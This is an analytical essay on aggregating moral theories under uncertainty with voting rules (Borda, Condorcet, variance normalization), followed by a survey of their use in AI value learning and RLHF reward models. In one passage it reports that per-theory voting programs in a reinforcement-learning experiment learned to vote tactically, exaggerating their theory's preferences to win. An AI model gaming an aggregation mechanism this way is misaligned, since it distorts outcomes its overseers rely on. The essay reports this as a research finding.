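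Jane's military decision tests the rule against MacAskill's main objection to Condorcet methods. Before she hears the argument for thoroughgoing non-consequentialism, bombing the factory (B) covers going in moderately armed (C), which leaves bombing the hospital (A), B and D. Afterwards, A covers B, which leaves A, C and D. The set improves by that theory's ranking because it loses B, which the theory ranks third, and gains C, which it ranks first. The Simpson–Kramer method, by contrast, moved from D to B, which the theory ranks lower.

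This advantage depends on leaving much of the decision open. Jane may still choose D before the update and A after it, although the theory she has come to believe more strongly ranks A last. Any fixed way of picking one option from the uncovered set would itself be a Condorcet method, so Moulin's theorem would apply to it. The size of the majorities also makes no difference under the rule. Credences of 30%, 30% and 40% produce the same cycle as credences of 49%, 49% and 2%, so Jason may hire any applicant in either case, even though in the second almost all his credence is in theories that rank B first or second.

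### Mixing ordinal and cardinal theories

Few people have credence only in merely ordinal theories. MacAskill and colleagues first ask what to do about cardinal theories whose units nobody can compare. Suppose someone divides her credence equally between a theory that scores A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 and a theory that scores them at 0, 90 and 100. The Borda rule ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it produces a three-way tie even though B is close to the top on both theories.

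Ted Lockhart, who wrote an early book on moral uncertainty, proposed giving every theory the same maximum and minimum. One objection is that this gives too much influence to theories that sort acts into two classes. For example, someone might have 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with very wide limits on how good or bad an act can be. If Lockhart's rule sets the scales across all possible decisions, a lie is as bad on the first theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the second, so she may not lie to a murderer even to save her family.

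Their alternative is variance normalization. Take a theory's scores, subtract the mean, and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In the example with three options, B then averages 0.59 and the others −0.30 each, so B wins. The authors want equally likely theories to have "equal say", and they offer two arguments that equal variance achieves this:

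- **Distance from indifference:** plot a theory's scores as a point in space, with one axis per option. Its distance from the nearest theory that scores all options equally is proportional to its standard deviation. A theory at distance zero has no influence on the choice.
- **Voting power:** start from complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided, and raise credence in one theory slightly. Only equal variance makes the resulting gain in expected choiceworthiness, as that theory measures it, the same for every theory.

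For mixed cases, they "very tentatively" propose normalizing the Borda scores of merely ordinal theories to the same variance as well, and then choosing the option with the highest expected score.

This final version of the rule treats ties differently, which is enough to reverse the trolley verdict. With three options of equal size, simple Kantianism's scores vary less than those of the strict rankings because it has a tie. Normalization therefore enlarges its scores by about 15% relative to the others, which puts A ahead of B by 0.30 to 0.28. Sophie should then do nothing even if the switch has only one position, although B wins in the paper's discussion of the case.

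In a more extreme example from Tarsney, ten merely ordinal theories rank a million options, and all of them place the same hundred above the rest. Nine also rank the 999,900 bad options in strict order, while the tenth ranks them all as equally bad. These ties reduce the spread of the tenth theory's scores, so after normalization each step in its ranking of the good options counts about 58 times as much, per unit of credence, as a step in any of the other rankings.

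Tarsney overstates the result in writing that the tenth theory's first choice would therefore win even if the theory had 1% of the credence. If the other nine all rank its second choice first and its first choice hundredth, the second choice wins easily. At 1% credence, a step on the tenth theory carries a weight of 0.58, against 0.99 for a step on which the other nine agree. The tenth theory has great influence when the others disagree with one another, but its first choice isn't guaranteed to win. The example is still damaging, since how a theory ranks options that every theory rejects shouldn't multiply its influence over the good ones. The unnormalized Borda rule avoids the problem because it gives each step between strictly ranked neighbours the same value on every theory.

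### Why not aggregate in stages?

A simpler idea is to combine the comparable cardinal theories first, turn the result into a ranking, and use the Borda rule to combine it with the merely ordinal theories. MacAskill once defended a procedure of this kind. The book rejects it because of the following case:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, merely ordinal | 4/9 | best | middle | worst |
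| Second, cardinal | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Third, cardinal, same unit | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two cardinal theories, the second and third, together favour C, then B, then A. That ranking carries 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If the person now loses all credence in the second theory, the first has 4/7 and the third 3/7, and A wins. Giving up a theory that ranks A first has made A the winner, which violates Updating Consistency. This happens because the second and third theories nearly cancel out, but the first stage still passes on their combined ranking at full weight. The single-step rule selects A both times.

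Tarsney sorts the possible responses to theories with different structures into three groups. One can enrich the sparser theories, as the Borda rule does, deplete the richer ones by ignoring whatever the others lack, or aggregate in stages. He thinks depletion discards too much. Suppose Alice has 49% credence in a theory on which the first of two options is better by 100, 49% in a comparable theory on which the second is better by 1, and 2% in a merely ordinal theory that also ranks the second higher. Under depletion, she should choose the second option because 51% of her credence favors it, despite the difference in stakes.

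He tentatively prefers two stages. People should first combine theories that call for the same rule, using that rule, and then combine the results with a rule that needs only the structure all theories share. He accepts that this violates Updating Consistency, and replies that the book's own rule does as well:

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
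| Second | 4/10 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 3/10 | 3/7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first two theories share a unit, and neither is comparable with the third. The book's rule normalizes comparable theories as a group. The huge negative score for C inflates the group's variance, so the difference between A and B under the first two theories almost disappears, and B wins because the third theory prefers it. Once the first theory drops out, the variance is no longer inflated and A wins by 4/7 to 3/7, so losing credence in a theory that ranks A first has again made A the winner.

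This counterexample contains no merely ordinal theory, and it does not affect the proof for the plain Borda rule. That proof requires each theory's scores to stay fixed while credences change, whereas here the scores depend on which other theories the person takes seriously. But the book rejected both Condorcet methods and aggregation in stages for violating Updating Consistency. If its own general rule violates it too, the objection to aggregation in stages is much weaker.

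Tarsney also found violations that arise when a person is uncertain about the facts as well as about morality. MacAskill and colleagues respond by taking one expectation over moral theories and states of the world together. But they must then override any theory with its own rule for handling risk, such as making the worst possible outcome as good as possible.

### Incomparable options

All these proposals become harder to apply when a theory leaves some options unranked, a case that MacAskill and colleagues set aside. Suppose that on some theory, staying to care for a sick parent and joining the resistance are incomparable, but joining with good equipment is better than joining without it. If each option's score is the number of options below it minus the number above it, joining well equipped gets 1, staying gets 0 and joining badly equipped gets −1. The scores rank staying between the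 two ways of joining, although on the theory it is incomparable with both. Adding worse ways of joining would increase the lead of joining well equipped over staying, although the two would still be incomparable.

Approval voting avoids this. Each theory approves an option unless it ranks another above it, and the option whose approving theories have the most total credence wins. Here the theory would approve both staying and joining well equipped. But when every theory ranks all the options, this rule is the same as My Favourite Option, so it requires the judge to convict.

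### Sequences that every theory counts as worse

Scoring each decision separately can also lead to bad results over a series of choices. Tarsney describes three equally likely cardinal theories and three choices. In each choice, one option is worth 1 on two theories and 0 on the third, while the alternative is worth 0 on those two and 10 on the third. Each theory is in the minority once. Someone who follows the majority each time gets a total of 2 on every theory. The opposite choices would have given her 10 on every theory, assuming that value adds up across choices.

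Tarsney directs this argument at depletion, but he notes that enrichment avoids it only if it compares theories in the same way across decisions. The narrow version of variance normalization does not do this. With two options, it makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the majority wins each time.

Gustafsson reaches a similar result with two theories and a foreseen change of mind. Someone has credence 1/2 in each theory and knows that a new paper will raise her credence in one of them to, say, 0.6. She will then choose between an option worth 5 on the theory she finds more likely and 1 on the other, and an option worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the first option, whichever theory the paper supports. Whichever theory is true, the chance that the paper supports it is 0.6, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always taking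 the second option yields 4, so her plan is worse in expectation on both theories.

Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and variance normalization. It does so in this example because, with two theories and two options, all three rules choose the option that the more credible theory ranks higher. The theories in his example are all cardinal, so the case counts most heavily against variance normalization, which the book recommends for such theories. Jason's money pump is the closest counterpart for merely ordinal theories.

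Any fixed exchange rate between the two theories would prevent the loss. After news favouring the first theory, she would take the risky option only if a unit on the second theory were worth less than half a unit on the first. After the opposite news, she would take it only if a unit on the second were worth more than two units on the first. No rate satisfies both conditions. The broad version of variance normalization would supply a fixed rate, but only to someone who could survey every conceivable option. MacAskill and colleagues preferred the narrow version because of this difficulty.

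## Voting rules in AI value aggregation, 2017 to 2026

AI researchers use voting rules for two tasks. The first is to choose what a machine should do when it has credences over several moral theories, which is the same problem Julia and Jason face. The second is to combine many people's preferences into a single standard for a machine's behaviour. Much of the mathematics carries over to the second task, but the voters are people rather than moral theories.

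### Machines with credences over moral theories

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed building machines that are uncertain about morality by design, because moral philosophers disagree widely. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, credit him with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI but note that he gave no concrete algorithms or experiments. They supplied both, using reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent has a fixed credence in each moral theory, and its reward under each theory is the choiceworthiness of its actions according to that theory. All the theories they use are cardinal. In an appendix they suggest using Borda scores to convert merely ordinal theories into cardinal ones, but they don't test this.

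"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" compares two schemes, Nash voting and variance voting. In Nash voting, each theory has its own program, trained to maximize that theory's reward, and every program gets the same budget of votes. At each step the programs cast votes from this budget for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. In variance voting, the agent estimates how much choiceworthiness each action will lead to on each theory, rescales the estimates so that all theories have the same average variance, and adds them up, weighted by credence.

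The test environments are small grids based on the trolley problem. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, and deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes. In the simplest grid, the agent can divert a trolley from a group of up to ten people towards one person. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won however large the group was, because each program spent its whole voting budget on the action it ranked highest. When the agent faced two such problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the programs saved some votes and the stakes began to affect the outcome. Under variance voting, the stakes affected the outcome even in a single problem.

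The narrow version of variance normalization ignores the stakes in a choice between two options. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging the variance over the situations the agent encounters, so an unusually large gap stays large. This gives the agent one exchange rate for a whole series of decisions without surveying every conceivable option. But the rate depends on the agent's behavior, and therefore on its credences, so it can still shift when they change. Such a shift caused the problem in Gustafsson's example.

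A second grid offers a compromise, which is to divert the trolley. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley (−1 on utilitarianism, −4 on deontology), divert it towards two people (−2 and −1), or let it hit the larger group (minus the size of the group, and 0). Nash voting almost never led the agent to divert the trolley, but variance voting did when the credences were fairly close. The Borda rule would have done no better than Nash voting. If the group has more than two people, the two theories rank the options in exactly opposite orders, so with credence c in utilitarianism, pushing scores 2c, diverting scores 1 and doing nothing scores 2(1 − c). Diverting can at best tie. The Borda rule ignores the sizes of the gaps between the values, which make diverting look attractive.

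Nash voting did sometimes produce the compromise after the researchers trained the programs without telling them which opponent they would face. The programs had evidently been voting tactically earlier. Although theories themselves don't vote tactically, as MacAskill observed, a program rewarded for securing the outcome its theory prefers can learn to exaggerate the theory's preferences.

Variance voting was sensitive to irrelevant options. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, the agent never took it but became much more likely to do nothing. In a single decision with five people on the track and only two options, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds one half. Adding doomsday and normalizing over all three options raises this threshold to about 89%, because most of utilitarianism's variance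 then comes from an action that is worst under both theories. Nash voting was immune to this problem.

In the last grid, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. With a standard learning method, the agent often lied and then didn't push, which is no better than doing nothing under utilitarianism and worse under deontology. This happened because each theory's value estimates assumed that the theory would also control the next step. Estimating values from the joint policy's actual next action fixed the problem. The researchers trained each variant only once, with two theories and hand-picked scores, so the experiments are useful for showing how a rule can fail but provide little evidence about which rule would work best in a realistic setting.

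Later work also combines cardinal verdicts. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki, in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, use maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) to aggregate the outputs of models based on three ethical theories. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that aggregation should also reflect the circumstances, since consequentialism assumes that agents can predict consequences, which they often cannot. Their method violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too. They explain the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

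Such a reversal can occur if a theory's weight differs between options. Suppose one theory scores A at 10 and B at 9, and another scores A at 2 and B at 1. The first theory gets 10% of the weight for A, whose consequences are hard to predict, and 90% for B, with the rest going to the second theory. The weighted totals are then 2.8 for A and 8.2 for B, so B wins although both theories prefer A. Calling this a known paradox explains the arithmetic but doesn't give the agent a reason to choose an option that every theory ranks lower.

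### A parliament of survey respondents

A machine's credences could also come from the public. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) represents a society's moral disagreement as a small number of classes with distinct preferences, estimated from people's choices. In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) apply Borda voting to data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about a self-driving car with failing brakes. They used responses from the 51,122 people who answered all 13 dilemmas.

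The researchers wrote six principles as formulas. One, for example, maximizes years of life saved, counting every child as 10 years old, every adult as 35 and every senior as 60, and assuming a life expectancy of 85. They based each respondent's credence in a principle on how many of her choices clearly fitted it, then gave each principle seats in a 100-seat parliament in proportion to its credence. They compared Borda voting, majority voting and My Favourite Theory by how many of the six principles each outcome respected or violated.

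Borda voting seemed to do well on average, and with so many respondents the standard error was negligible, but Kuilman and colleagues decline to call it significantly better because they distrust the standard of evaluation. Counting respected principles is informative only if the formulas capture what matters. They had left out virtue ethics because it is hard to formalize, and the survey offered only a choice between two groups of victims, whereas real driving involves probabilities of injury. They call this "garbage in, garbage out". A machine might also misapply a sound principle, such as by learning to treat "halfway across the crosswalk" as "crossing legally". They conclude that work on voting systems has moved ahead without first solving these problems.

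The experiment is also a weak test of the Borda rule because every dilemma had only two options. With two options, the Borda rule is the same as majority voting, except in how it treats principles that favour neither side. The experiment therefore didn't test the rule's distinctive feature, which is that it takes account of an option's place in a longer ranking.

### Reward models as Borda counts

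Chatbot developers mostly rely on people's judgements rather than explicit moral theories. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The usual method, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability

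e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)),

where u is the score, and looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

This is reasonable if annotators share one standard and sometimes make mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that if annotators instead differ in ways missing from the model's input, such as their income, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which here means a response's average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can give any response any score. The result also holds with a standard penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

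The reason is easiest to see without the penalty, when the best fit makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B gets the highest reward although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The fitted reward model predicts that about 58% of annotators prefer B to A. If the developers drop C, A gets the higher reward.

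*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also states the theorem for uneven sampling. A response's Borda score is then the probability that an annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn response. In the example, B outscores A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. The sampling distribution thus serves as the measure over options, but often nobody has chosen it deliberately. If the chatbot tends to produce many paraphrases of C, C's share rises. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), discussing work by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig, notes that the model changes as developers collect data. The shares may therefore also drift during training.

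Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a fix in 2025, which Halpern and colleagues describe. It represents responses as points in a space and weights each response by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Near-duplicates therefore divide one region between them, and adding another barely changes the rewards. Developers still have to decide what counts as close, so Tarsney's doubts about finding a principled measure also apply here.

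Many developers replace the annotators' split judgements on each pair of responses with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. In the example, the Copeland rule puts A first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied disagreement between two objectives. Half the comparisons in their data favored the more helpful response and half favored the less harmful one, without labels showing which objective applied. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the unsafe response to 52% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The rate was 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone and 25% for one trained on the mixture. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and judged responses by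 the bottom of the range. This lowered the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### When the model cannot give every response its own score

In practice, a reward model computes its scores from features that responses share, so it cannot adjust each response's score separately. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that if scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the best-fitting model may violate unanimity by scoring one response above another that every annotator prefers, which the unrestricted Borda count never does.

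Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example with only one voter. Responses are points on a plane, and scores rise in a single direction. One response is far to the right, and the other two are close together on the left. If there is a limit on how steeply scores can rise, the best fit makes them rise towards the distant response, even if that puts the two neighbours in the wrong order. Disagreement among voters limits the scores in a similar way.

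Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, including those whose scores are polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable bounds on their parameters, simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. They show that unanimity holds for weighted sums in an idealized case, where comparisons point equally in all directions and have equal lengths, and infer that developers could make progress by choosing the comparisons carefully. Even in that case, the model can fail to reproduce a consistent majority ranking. Their voters are written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, so the results are relevant to a machine with several moral principles as well as to a crowd of annotators.

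### Maximal lotteries and the case for Borda

The maximal lottery, an alternative in Condorcet's tradition, is a set of probabilities over responses that no other set beats on average in pairwise majority comparisons. If a Condorcet winner exists, it gets all the probability, so A wins in the annotator example. In Jason's hiring cycle, applicant A would get a 20% chance and B and C 40% each, although the Borda rule ranks B last. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method in which chatbots compete against one another, is designed to find this kind of solution.

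Ecoffet and Lehman object to random choice under moral uncertainty because an agent that chooses at random at every step will eventually do something it is almost certain is wrong. This is a serious objection to picking a theory at random, but it has less force against maximal lotteries, which give no chance to an option that loses to every other option.

Paul Gölz and colleagues compared the rules by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility available and the average utility a rule achieves. The parameter η measures how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences in utility. Halpern and colleagues report that, for large η, the distortion of maximal lotteries is at most about η/2, and that no rule can do better with one comparison per annotator. The Borda count's distortion is at least about η and could grow as fast as η².

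These are worst cases. In the Borda count's defence, Halpern and colleagues note that it favours widely acceptable responses over those with narrow majority support, though critics reply that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by average utility if the effects of hidden differences between annotators are independent and identically distributed across responses. Maskin's argument, which infers strength of preference from rank, also applies better to annotators than to merely ordinal theories.

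The form of the data gives another reason to use the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it is the only scoring rule, up to rescaling, computable from pairwise percentages. Two annotators who rank three responses A, B, C and C, B, A produce the same percentages as two who rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. A rule with unequal steps between ranks would score these two pairs of annotators differently, so it can't be computed from the percentages alone. MacAskill and colleagues had to defend equal steps as a principle, but a developer who has only pairwise data and wants a scoring rule must use them. Condorcet methods such as Copeland's remain available.

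### How annotators differ from theories

Dishonesty is a real objection to the Borda count in preference training, because people can misreport their preferences. In the example, if the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, the win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A would win.

People also have claims to fair treatment, whereas a moral theory isn't wronged if it loses because someone finds it improbable. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on user feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. These students have grounds for complaint, and majority rule wouldn't help them either, because most users would rather not read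 about the grants.

The comparisons also don't record how much is at stake for each group. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest. The annotators split evenly between A and B, and B is better on average. If B is instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, they still split evenly, but B is worse on average. No rule based only on these choices can distinguish the two cases.

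Developers can collect more information about preferences when the voters are people. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator can identify the mix of preferences in a population, and that the time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. But if MacAskill and colleagues are right that the gap between murder and lying has no size on Kant's theory, no such questioning could measure it.
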